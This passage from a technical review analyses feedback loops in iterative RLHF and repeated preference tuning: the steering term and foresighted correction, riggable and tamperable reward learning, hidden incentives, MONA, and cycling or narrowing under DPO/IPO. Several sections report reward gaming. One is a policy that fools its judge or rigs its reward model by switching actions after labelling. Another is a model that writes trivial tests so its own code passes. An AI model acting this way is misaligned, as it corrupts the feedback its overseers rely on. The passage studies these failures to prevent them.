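Whether they eventually stop moving is uncertain. Wolf and colleagues borrow a test from research on predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is stable if refitting it to answers from the policy it has trained gives back the same reward model. Repeated refitting is sure to reach such a point under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO does not guarantee that, because a slight change in which answer scores highest can send the policy somewhere quite different.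 (*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats the same coupling as a game between the two learners.)

Stability would not be enough in any case, since a policy and reward model that are locked in can also be stable.

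## Why retraining the reward model can fail to correct it

Some of the AlpacaFarm policies stayed stuck even though their answers received accurate labels in every round. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) trace such failures to the ordinary training step, which treats the reward model as fixed and so ignores how the policy's outputs will change it at the next retraining. They work out the missing part of the gradient and add it back as a correction. Earlier papers had warned about this kind of foresight, because an agent that accounts for its influence on its own reward may learn to manipulate that reward.

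### Stuck on correct labels

An invented example with two actions shows how correct labels can fail to fix a reward model. Action 1 is worth 2, and action 2 is worth 1. The reward model has a single weight, w, and scores each action as w times the action's number. At the start w is 1, so action 1 scores 1 and action 2 scores 2.

The policy trains on these scores and learns to take action 2. A judge correctly labels its reward as 1, and refitting lowers w to 0.5. The reward model now correctly scores action 2 at 1, but it scores action 1 at only 0.5. The policy keeps taking action 2, and further retraining changes nothing because the reward model makes no errors on the data it receives.

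Labels on action 1 would not correct this reward model's ranking, because at any positive weight it scores action 2 twice as high as action 1. Fitting w to equal numbers of labels on both actions gives w = 0.8, so the scores are 0.8 and 1.6, still in the wrong order. A reward model with a separate number for each action would need only one label on each to rank them correctly.

### The policy leads and the reward model follows

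Gauthier and colleagues describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, and the reward model is the follower because it is trained on the policy's outputs.

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the policy's objective, its average reward minus the KL penalty. L(θ, φ) is the reward model's loss on outputs from policy θ, and φ*(θ) is the φ that minimises this loss. Once the reward model has responded, the policy's objective is

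F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

Because θ appears twice, the gradient has two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. The second part, the steering term, is the effect of the reward model's parameters on the policy's reward multiplied by the policy's effect on those parameters.

To find dφ*/dθ, note that the slope of L with respect to φ is zero at the best fit. If θ changes slightly, φ has to move just enough to bring the slope back to zero. This gives

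dφ*/dθ = −(L_φφ)⁻¹ L_φθ,

where L_φφ is the curvature of the loss and L_φθ is the change in its slope when the policy changes.

In the two-action example, let p be the probability of action 2. Least squares gives w = 2/(1 + 3p), and the average action is 1 + p, so F = 2(1 + p)/(1 + 3p). F falls as p rises, from 2 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. At p = 0.5, the ordinary gradient is +0.8, which makes action 2 more likely. The steering term is −1.44, because taking action 2 more often lowers w and therefore every score. The full gradient is their sum, −0.64, which favours action 1.

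*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws a related distinction for environments that react to the policy. A policy is stable if it is the best response to the environment it brings about, and optimal if it earns the most once the environment has reacted. Here, always taking action 2 is stable and always taking action 1 is optimal. Always taking action 1 isn't stable, because a reward model fitted to data from that policy has w = 2 and scores action 2 at 4, higher than action 1. Ordinary training would therefore move away from the optimal policy even if it started there.

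### Influence functions and alignment collapse

The steering term can also take the form of an extra reward for each output. An influence function gives the change in the fitted parameters when one training example counts slightly more:

I(y) = −(L_φφ)⁻¹ ∇φ ℓ(y),

where ℓ(y) is the loss on output y. Making an output more likely has the same effect as giving it more weight in the reward model's training data. The full gradient is therefore an ordinary policy gradient on the reward

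r(y) + g · I(y),

where r(y) is the current score and g is the gradient of the policy's average score with respect to φ. An output earns a bonus if training on it would raise that average, and a penalty if it would lower it.

Gauthier and colleagues call what happens when training omits this term "alignment collapse". In their account, the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces the errors. They also define collapse by its outcome, as a failure to reach the solution of the leader–follower game. This second definition fits their examples better. When the labels are correct, retraining lowers the score of an overrated output, so it does not directly reinforce that error.

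### One step of the correction

The exact steering term is hard to compute. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) notes that existing methods for computing the leader's full gradient require the follower's reward function. A reward model has a corresponding obstacle, because its loss on an output depends on a label that nobody has until a judge sees the output. Computing the exact term also requires inverting a matrix with one row for every parameter of the reward model.

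Gauthier and colleagues simplify the problem by treating that matrix as the identity and counting only the effect of each output on its own score. With a squared-error loss, their correction, called foresighted policy optimisation, adds

−c (r(y) − U(y)) ‖∇φ r(y)‖²

to the policy's objective. U is the true utility, and c sets the strength. The correction penalises overrated outputs and rewards underrated ones.

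For a linear reward model, ∇φ r(y) is just the action. Suppose the weight is 1, the action is 2 and the true utility is 1. The predicted reward is 2, so the error is 1. Ignoring a small weight decay, one reward-model step at a rate of 0.005 gives

new weight = 1 − 2 × 0.005 × 1 × 2 = 0.98.

The action's score falls by 0.04, from 2 to 1.96. With c = 0.1, the correction is −0.1 × 1 × 2² = −0.4, so it lowers the policy's objective by ten times that amount.

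The correction must be strong enough to change which action ranks higher. In the two-action example, underrated action 1 gains 0.1, so the corrected totals are 1.1 for action 1 and 1.6 for action 2. The policy still favors action 2, and the order reverses only if the coefficient is above 0.2.

Since the true utility is usually unavailable, the paper also has a "lookahead" version, which compares an output's scores under two successive versions of the reward model. If the score is lower under the newer version, the output was probably overrated. In the example, the change is −0.04, and multiplying it by ten recovers the −0.4. For new outputs, this method assumes that the reward model's latest change was in the right direction.

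Foresight can also stop the circling in the two-number imitation example. The expert is at 0, the policy is at x, and both learners take steps of h = 0.1. Each reward-model step lowers w by hx, so accounting for ten future steps adds a steering term of −x to the policy's gradient. The policy's update becomes x + h(w − x), and the distance from the solution shrinks to about 1% of its starting value in 100 steps, as it did when a penalty damped the reward model.

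### The linear and neural-network experiments

In the first experiment, an action is a list of 50 numbers. True utility peaks at 10 when the first three are 2 and the other 47 are 0. The linear reward model starts with weights near 1 on the first three numbers and small random weights on the rest. Over 300 rounds, ordinary training moved the 47 irrelevant numbers further from 0, and true utility dropped. With the correction, the policy ended close to the peak.

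Gauthier and colleagues prove that a simplified version gets stuck. Each round, the policy moves straight to the best action for the current weights, which is a multiple of the weight vector. The reward model's update then adds a multiple of that action to the weights. This can lengthen or shorten the weight vector but never turn it, so the policy stays on one line. With the experiment's settings and a typical random start, the best utility anywhere on that line works out to about 6, but the policy settles at about 3.9. The reward model also predicts about 3.9 there, so it has almost no error left to correct.

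The reward model in this case predicts the right reward for the policy's current action but has the wrong slope around it, and the policy gradient follows the slope. Labels on slightly different actions would provide evidence about the slope.

The second experiment used lists of 10 numbers and a reward model with two layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, the policy trained the ordinary way first approached the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected policy came close to it, and this result held across five random seeds. The policies' paths seem to oscillate when plotted in two dimensions, but their true utility did not oscillate.

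Two changes to the reward model rescued ordinary training without any foresight:

- Widening both layers to 256 units largely removed the collapse.
- Keeping every past output in the training data brought the small reward model's policy near the best action. Each round added five outputs, so the data reached 20,000 by the end.

Buffers holding the latest 1, 50 or 500 outputs gave no consistent improvement with size. Even 500 outputs covers only the last 100 rounds.

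The small network guided the policy well when it kept all its data, so its failure with 50 outputs must be partly due to forgetting, not just to the network being too weak. A wider network may lose less of what it learned from old data when it trains on new data.

The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. This assumption failed at all 81 points checked during one run. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed with the full curvature, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 means identical directions).

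### The language-model experiment

The third experiment trained a policy, the small chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers of up to 32 tokens to one prompt. Ordinary training picked the answer with the highest reward-model score and fine-tuned the policy on it. The corrected versions added the correction to each score before picking. An "oracle", a program standing in for the human judge, then compared the chosen answer with a reference answer. The reward model trained on that comparison, with only its last layer changing.

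Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 prompts of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One corrected version used the oracle's preferences to compute the correction, and the other used lookahead.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle correction against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
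| Lookahead correction against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Oracle correction against lookahead correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result is weak. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and the reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was trained only once, so these tests don't account for variation between runs. The estimate worked reasonably well. It agreed with the oracle about 93% of the time on whether the reward model was overrating an answer, and it changed the choice of answer at 224 of the 500 steps.

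The oracle result is stronger but hard to interpret. The oracle was a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the same model the policy started from, and it scored answers by the probability it assigned to their words. Oracle access therefore pulled the policy towards text that was already likely under the starting model, much as a KL penalty would. The published comparisons leave out the starting model, so the correction may have limited the damage from training without improving the policy beyond its starting point.

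Some of the wins may also reflect caution. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the model from ordinary training correctly answered that none do, while the oracle-corrected model replied that it couldn't provide information. The judge's instructions were to penalise confident false statements, which favours a model that declines to answer. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happened. All three models scored close to 49% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

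### How much of the gain comes from foresight

In the oracle versions, the correction gives the policy more than foresight, because it contains the true utility. The linear experiment's objective, apart from a cost on large actions, can be rewritten as

(1 − c‖y‖²) × predicted reward + c‖y‖² × true utility.

At the best action, ‖y‖² is 12 and c is 0.1, so the true utility has a weight of 1.2 and the predicted reward a weight of −0.2. Near the peak, the policy is training almost entirely on the true utility, which very likely helps.

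The language-model experiment has the same imbalance. Ordinary training used the oracle's preference on one answer per step, while the oracle correction used it on all eight. A fairer baseline would let ordinary training use those extra judgements, for instance by adding the oracle's rating to each score. If this baseline did as well as the oracle correction, the gain would come from the additional outside signal. Lookahead avoids this problem, so its small advantage is better evidence for foresight.

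### What goes wrong when every label is right

An appendix to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* explains the failure more simply than the main text does. It treats the reward model's score as the true utility plus an error, and the policy gradient raises both. The policy moves into a region where the error is large. Retraining on the labels corrects the error there, but by then the policy has moved to another region.

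If the labels are correct, retraining therefore fails only when something else is wrong. The reward model may be unable to express the true utility, as in the two-action example. It may forget old corrections, as the buffer tests suggest. Or the policy may move too far between updates; in the neural-network experiment, it took 15 steps for each round of reward-model training. A larger reward model, a longer memory or slower policy updates would address these problems. The AlpacaFarm runs in which over-optimisation fell from round to round had two such protections, pooled data and a fresh start for the policy.

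Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, take a more favourable view of the ordinary policy gradient. They argue that a policy maximising its reward finds the examples the reward model handles worst, which are the most useful for retraining it. They prove that this holds locally if training exposes the reward model's errors, the reward model's loss is sensitive to them, and the KL penalty doesn't dominate.

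SAVE retrains the reward model without new outside labels. It estimates the average score for each prompt, treats answers scoring above that estimate as good and those below it as bad, and widens the gap between the two groups' scores. Average accuracy on six reward-model tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with the improved reward model won 33.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, up from 30.2%. But like R2M, SAVE learns from the reward model's own rankings, so it tends to reinforce the mistakes that the policy finds.

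### An agent that chooses what it will learn to want

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it. In the paper's running example, a child asks a parent which career to aim for. Banking is easy and earns 10 under the banker's reward function, while medicine earns 1 under the doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function the agent expects to learn.

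An agent will give up reward to rig the learning process. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 9 points is more than 1. An agent may also avoid learning. In a grid-world version where both parents would say "doctor", an agent that asks neither keeps weighting the two reward functions equally. It goes for the banker's money, which it values at 4.9, but its true reward is −0.1, whereas going for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

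Preventing rigging isn't enough. In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for playing white and black. Each remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent now gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition. In an *uninfluenceable* process, the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can only reveal.

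*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines feedback tampering as an agent influencing the training of its reward function in ways the designers did not intend. An agent has a motive to tamper whenever it can increase the reward it receives by influencing that training. The steering term measures how strong that motive is.

### When foresight corrects and when it corrupts

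Retraining on the policy's own outputs is riggable, meaning the policy can influence which reward model is learned, even if every label is correct. The labels depend only on facts, but the fitted reward model also depends on which of the policy's outputs the judge sees. In the two-action example, fitting to labels on action 1 gives w = 2, and fitting to labels on action 2 gives w = 0.5.

The leader–follower game makes this influence harmless in the example by requiring the policy to commit, so that the same policy supplies the data and collects the reward. Always taking action 1 then earns 2 and always taking action 2 earns 1, which are their true values. When training happens in rounds, the policy makes no such commitment, because it keeps changing after the reward model has been refitted. The policy then earns the most by taking action 1 while the judge is labelling, which raises w to 2,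 and switching to action 2 afterwards. Action 2 now scores 4, although it is worth 1.

Foresight can also cause problems when the policy can mislead the judge, as the simulated robot did when it put its hand between the object and the camera. Suppose that action 2 fools the judge into a label of 5, but the policy loses 2.5 points each time it takes that action. At the starting weight of 1, action 1 scores 1 and action 2 nets −0.5, so ordinary training picks action 1. Refitting raises the weight w to 2, and action 1 still scores higher, with 2 against 1.5. A policy that foresees the judge's mistake commits to action 2, which nets 2.5 once the reward model is refit to the label of 5.

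| Situation | Ordinary training | Training with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, and the policy must commit | Settles on action 2 | Chooses action 1 |
| Correct labels, but the policy can change after labelling | Settles on action 2 | Takes action 1 during labelling, then action 2 |
| Action 2 fools the judge at a cost of 2.5 | Settles on action 1 | Chooses action 2 |

The simplified correction is probably safer than the exact steering term. It counts only an output's effect on its own score, so it doesn't reward the policy for making the reward model lenient towards other outputs, which the plan of switching after labelling relies on. When the labels are correct, it always counteracts the reward model's error. But it doesn't protect against a judge who can be fooled, because it would treat an output that the judge overrates as one that the reward model underrates.

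Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so with the exact term, a policy could also gain by choosing outputs that raise the scores of its own answers and the reference answers together. Subtracting the average reference score from the policy's reward would remove this gain.

### Foresight that enters through selection

Ordinary training leaves out the steering term, so it usually gives the policy no incentive to influence later reward models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that this protection can be lost by accident. It studies algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs, such as a news recommender that makes its users easier to predict. An incentive to do this can be hidden, meaning that the learner behaves as if it did not exist. Adding an outer loop that selects among learners can make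 them act on an incentive that short-sighted training had kept hidden.

One experiment used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 points and raises its next reward by 1. An agent trained only on immediate reward should always defect, which earns −0.5 per step, although always cooperating would earn 0. A plain policy-gradient learner did defect. The experiment then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Each learner's own training still gave no credit for future reward, but learners that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied.

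Even without an outer loop, an agent trained with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it counted only immediate reward. The agent mostly repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated on the previous move. Q-learning credited that benefit to the current move instead of the previous one.

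In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change in interests appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so weak learners may pass a test that stronger ones would fail.

Developers of chat models could create a similar outer loop by taking several policies through rounds of retraining and keeping the one with the highest score from its own reward model. This would favour a policy whose earlier outputs had shifted its reward model towards giving higher scores. Selecting the policy using new, independent judgements would remove that particular advantage.

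Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, a remedy that rotates learners through copies of the environment so that each learner's influence benefits a different learner. The equivalent here would be to train each policy on a reward model fitted to a different policy's outputs. Context swapping brought undesirable behaviour close to the baseline in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender.

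### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend myopic rather than foresighted policy optimisation. Their method trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still follow long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer rather than from the rewards of later steps.

One experiment with MONA used a language model that writes tests for a programming task and then writes code to pass them, so its first step shapes the reward for its second. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was much better. This held on average over ten random seeds.

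MONA does not stop the agent from misleading the overseer about the current step, and it gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems because they consider the risks too limited to justify the loss in performance. The overseer's estimate also must not depend on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues let it depend on outcomes, manipulation could return despite the short-sighted training.

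Armstrong and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the agent pursues the reward function it would have learned under some fixed default policy. The agent's actual behaviour then has no effect on the reward function it pursues. In the grid world, an agent built this way went straight to the right goal when it already knew what the mother would say. A reward model treated this way, however, would be trained only on the default policy's outputs, much like the frozen reward models that policies over-optimised. A reward model needs fresh labels on the current policy's outputs to stay accurate, but the policy influences it through those same labels.

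*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds a similar trade-off when the AI can influence people's own preferences. It compares eight definitions of alignment, and each either can permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

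## Repeated preference tuning that circles or narrows

Some popular methods tune a language model directly on comparisons, without training a separate reward model. The feedback loop remains because judges compare answers that come partly from the current policy, and their choices shape the next policy. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved that over many rounds of such tuning, the policy can circle without settling if the preferences are circular, and can lose nearly all its variety if they are consistent. Both can happen even when every comparison is accurate.

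### The reward inside the policy

The best-known of these methods is direct preference optimisation (DPO). A formula gives the best policy for a given reward under a KL penalty, and DPO inverts it to recover the reward from the policy. If the policy gives an answer probability p and the reference gives it q, that reward is ln(p/q), up to scale and a constant. DPO puts these implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy until they fit the judges' choices, so the policy also serves as the reward model.

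Chen and colleagues mainly study a closely related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), because its exact solution is simple. In IPO, an answer's implicit reward is its win rate, the probability that a judge prefers it to an answer drawn at random from the comparison data. This reward depends on the answers it is compared with, so when the policy changes and its new answers enter the data, the rewards change too, even if the judges' preferences stay the same.

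### One round and its three settings

Let p(i) be the current policy's probability for answer i, q(i) the probability under a fixed reference, and w(i) the answer's win rate. The next policy is

new p(i) ∝ p(i)^α × q(i)^(1−α) × exp(β w(i)).

Three settings control the loop:

- α is how far the reference follows the policy. At α = 0 the KL penalty always pulls towards the fixed reference, and at α = 1 the current policy replaces the reference every round.
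- β is how aggressive the update is. It is the reciprocal of the KL coefficient, so a large β means a weak penalty.
- λ is the share of on-policy data. The rest comes from a fixed source, such as an older model.

(The letters are Chen and colleagues' own. Their α has nothing to do with the entropy bonus, and their β is the inverse of the β used earlier for the KL penalty.)

The analysis assumes that the preferences are known exactly and that each round reaches the exact solution. Every answer also keeps some probability, so none disappears from the data. The failures therefore can't be explained by mislabelled comparisons or by answers missing from the data.

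### Circling under circular preferences

Suppose judges prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, each with probability ½ + a. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains that a group can form such a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. If three judges rank the answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, each preference in the cycle has two votes out of three, so a is 1/6.

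Suppose a = 0.3 and the policy writes answer 1 in 40% of cases and answers 2 and 3 in 30% each. Answer 3 has the highest win rate, 53%, because it beats answer 1, the most common answer. With α = 0.5, β = 6, λ = 1 and an even reference, the next policy writes answer 3 most often, at 38%. Two rounds later answer 2, which beats answer 3, leads at 40%, and answer 1 will lead next.

To find when this dies out, let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the amounts by which the three probabilities differ from one third. Close to the even mix, and with an even reference and fixed source, one round gives

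new d₁ = α d₁ + (aβλ/3)(d₂ − d₃),

with matching formulas for the other two. The first term shrinks the displacement by the factor α. The second comes from the win rates. Taken over all three answers, it points at right angles to the displacement and is aβλ/√3 times as long. By Pythagoras, each round multiplies the squared distance from the even mix by

α² + (aβλ)²/3.

If this exceeds 1, the policy spirals away from the even mix and keeps oscillating. The geometry is the same as in the two-number imitation example, but with one learner instead of two.

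For a = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the expression is 0.25 + 0.03(βλ)², which exceeds 1 when βλ is above 5. A separate theorem guarantees convergence from every starting policy if

α + (βλ/2)‖A‖ < 1,

where ‖A‖ measures the strength of the preferences and equals a√3 for this cycle. Here that means βλ below about 1.92. The second condition is stricter because it has to hold everywhere. Away from the even mix, probabilities can respond more strongly to a change in win rates, and the proof also adds the two terms as if they pointed the same way.

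Between 1.92 and 5, a policy that starts close enough to the even mix returns to it. The theorems don't show whether a policy that starts far away also returns to it or falls into a lasting cycle.

Halving λ halves the sideways push, so β can be twice as large before oscillation begins. The table shows the example with β = 6.

| On-policy share λ | βλ | Distance from the even mix, per round | What the theorems establish |
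|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | grows 15% | Oscillation |
| 0.5 | 3 | shrinks 28% | Convergence from nearby starts |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | shrinks 44% | Convergence from every start |

Mixing in data from a fixed source stops the circling, but that source then influences where the policy settles. Here the policy settles on the even mix because the source and the reference are both even.

At α = 1 the expression is always above 1, so no choice of β or λ prevents oscillation, though it can be very slow. With a = 0.3 and βλ = 1, the distance grows by 1.5% per round and a full cycle takes about 37 rounds. A developer who runs five rounds would see a small drift in one direction and have no reason to suspect a cycle.

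DPO oscillates more easily because its condition has 16(aβλ)²/3 in place of (aβλ)²/3, which lowers the threshold in the example from 5 to 1.25. A KL coefficient of 0.1, a common choice for DPO, corresponds to β = 10, so fully on-policy data would put the loop well past the threshold. But in practice, training takes a limited number of gradient steps and usually stops before reaching the exact solution, so each round changes the policy less than β implies.

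### Narrowing under consistent preferences

The second failure can happen without a cycle. Chen and colleagues assume that the answers can be ranked so that a higher-ranked answer does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. Bradley–Terry preferences always have this property.

Two answers are enough to show the effect. Judges prefer answer 1 to answer 2 60% of the time. Whatever mixture of the two is in the data, answer 1's win rate is 0.1 higher. Let L be the log-odds of answer 1, ln(p(1)/p(2)), and L_ref the same quantity for the fixed reference. Each round gives

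new L = αL + (1 − α)L_ref + 0.1β,

and for α below 1 this settles at L_ref + 0.1β/(1 − α).

With β = 10 and an even reference, the policy settles at a 73% chance of writing answer 1 when α = 0, 88% when α = 0.5 and 99.995% when α = 0.9. At α = 1 it never settles, because the log-odds of answer 1 rise by 1 every round. The probability of answer 1 reaches 99% after five rounds and keeps rising. A modest majority preference becomes near-certainty because each round applies the same preference to a reference that already reflects it.

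Chen and colleagues give the quantity that drives this collapse as βλ/(1 − α). Including λ is imprecise, because their update multiplies win rates by β alone and their matching theorem for DPO uses β/(1 − α). In the two-answer example, λ has no effect. With more answers, it matters only by changing which opponents the answers face, which can strengthen or weaken the collapse. In the simulations, more on-policy data slightly raised the final entropy. One possible reason is that two top answers that tie head to head may differ only in how badly they beat weaker ones, and on-policy data contains few weaker answers. A developer who cuts λ to stop a policy circling should therefore not expect the change to preserve variety.

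For the same reason, a diverse fixed data source doesn't remove the tendency. It changes the opponents, but the better answer does at least as well as the other against each of them, so it keeps its advantage under any mixture of opponents. A diverse reference helps more, though not by much when α is high. Chen and colleagues write that the influence of any fixed source fades over the rounds, which is true of the reference at α = 1. When α is below 1, each round adds the reference back, and it keeps its full weight in the final log-odds, but the preference term is multiplied by 1/(1 − α). A reference that gives answer 2 in 73% of cases lowers the final share of answer 1 from 88% to 73% at α = 0.5, but only from 99.995% to 99.988% at α = 0.9.

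In this case, the policy narrows onto the answer that most judges prefer. It loses variety but keeps the right ranking, so this is entropy collapse without lock-in. Collapse under majority voting is different because the surviving answer can be wrong. The lost variety still matters to the 40% who preferred the other answer, and to anyone who wants to retrain the policy after preferences have changed.

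The ranking is less reliable when preferences are only loosely consistent. Suppose answer 1 beats answers 2 and 3 51% of the time, while answer 2 beats answer 3 99% of the time. Against an even mix of all three, answer 2 has a win rate of 66% and answer 1 only 51%, so IPO ranks answer 2 first. If the data came almost entirely from answer 2, answer 1 would rank first, at 51% against 50%. Chen and colleagues prove that when one answer beats every other, some choice of data always ranks it first, and that data weighted towards good answers can do this. On-policy data can therefore correct the ranking, even though it also contributes to the circling.

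Real models can lose variety during preference tuning, but some lose most of it earlier. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked output diversity in related models across their training stages. One line of models had its main loss at the DPO stage. Another had its main loss earlier, during training on example answers, and DPO then slightly increased diversity on three maths and code tasks. Since much of the narrowing can happen before any preference loop starts, low variety in a finished model is weak evidence that a loop caused it.

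### The HelpSteer simulations

Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated model answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four answers each. For every pair of answers, they picked one of the five attributes at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This produced 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 strongly consistent ones. They left out the remaining third, which were neither.

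They then ran the update for 3,000 rounds on each set. On the cyclic sets, the average size of the oscillations grew with α and with βλ, although the size varied a lot from set to set. On the consistent sets, raising either setting pushed the final entropy towards zero. These main runs fixed λ at 0.5, so a higher βλ always meant a higher β. Further runs varied λ separately, and in those runs more on-policy data slightly raised the entropy. With DPO, the size of the oscillations depended heavily on β and λ but little on α.

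The ratings are real, but the cycles come from how the pairs were built. A judge might compare answers A and B on correctness, B and C on verbosity, and C and A on helpfulness. Ratings on any single attribute rank the answers, so a judge who always used the same attribute, or a fixed weighting of all five, would never produce a cycle. The rate of 118 out of 7,497, or 1.6%, is therefore weak evidence of how often people's preferences are cyclic. A better test would have averaged the five preference probabilities for each pair, which represents a population of judges who each care about one attribute. Any remaining cycles would come from disagreement between judges, as in the three-judge example.

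Researchers commonly build cyclic preference data by switching between rating attributes. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which proposes a preference model that can represent cycles, built its cyclic test sets this way, with 216 to 363 examples in each.

The experiments also did not train a language model. They applied the formula to tables of four answers, which confirms that the predicted behaviour extends beyond the three-answer case in the proof. Real pipelines differ in ways that could matter more, because a neural network generalises between answers and prompts, its training stops early, and developers run only a few rounds. Lambert notes that reports on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude describe several stages of training on human feedback, and that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. So nobody outside the companies can estimate α, β and λ for most deployed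 models.

When *AIPO* (2024) repeated preference tuning on actual language models, performance improved but the answers became much longer. This result is closer to ordinary over-optimisation than to the circling or narrowing described in theory.

### How often preferences are cyclic

How much circling matters in practice depends on how often real preferences form cycles among the best answers. Cycles among bad answers matter little because a well-trained policy rarely produces those answers.

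Theoretical estimates of how often preferences form cycles vary widely. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) drew random populations of judges, each with a consistent ranking of three answers, and found that about 6% of the populations had cyclic majorities. It also proves that, under one model of random preferences, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. A language model can write an enormous number of answers to any prompt, but many of the resulting cycles would have tiny margins, and when a is small, oscillation requires a large β. For the three-judge cycle with a = 1/6, the threshold at α = 0.5 is already βλ = 9.

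Evidence from votes suggests that there is usually a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish local elections and in 74% of 22,309 polls on a free voting website. The remaining polls were not necessarily all cyclic, since ties also prevent a Condorcet winner and are common in small groups. The experiment in *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014) is closer to the case of written answers. Finnish participants judged written proposals, and 38 of 41 topics had a Condorcet winner.

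Votes on chatbots are harder to interpret. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, but correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Preferences can therefore deviate from the formula without being cyclic. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) found signs of possible cycles in Chatbot Arena data and fewer in votes collected inside ordinary apps. Both works compare whole models over many prompts, and averaging can hide a cycle that occurs on one prompt.

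Many developers now use AI judges in place of people, and these judges produce cycles more often. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a rate of 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model.

Some of these cycles must be noise. If a judge compares three equally good answers in pairs and picks at random, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples look cyclic. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo was generally less consistent when the models it compared were closer in quality, as we would expect from noise. Random cycles are also less dangerous in a feedback loop. If judges label new answers each round, random errors push the policy in different directions, whereas sustained circling requires the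 same cycle every round.

Cyclic preferences may also have causes other than noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's cyclic choices can come from a mixture of several consistent orderings, much like those of a group of judges who disagree. Collecting more labels from such a model would measure the cycle more precisely but would not remove it.

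### Nash policies as a reply

If preferences are cyclic, no single answer is best, but a mixture of answers can be a Nash policy, meaning that judges prefer its answers at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the three-answer cycle, the Nash policy writes each answer equally often. A policy that mostly writes answer 1 doesn't qualify because it loses to one that always writes answer 3.

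*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) made this policy the goal of training and added a KL penalty. Its algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the initial policy. For policies simple enough to write as a table of probabilities, the final policy provably reaches the equilibrium. The paper also adapts the method to neural networks and tests it on summarising text.

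The loop that Chen and colleagues analyse has nearly the same target. If all the data is on-policy and the policy has stopped changing, the update formula reduces to

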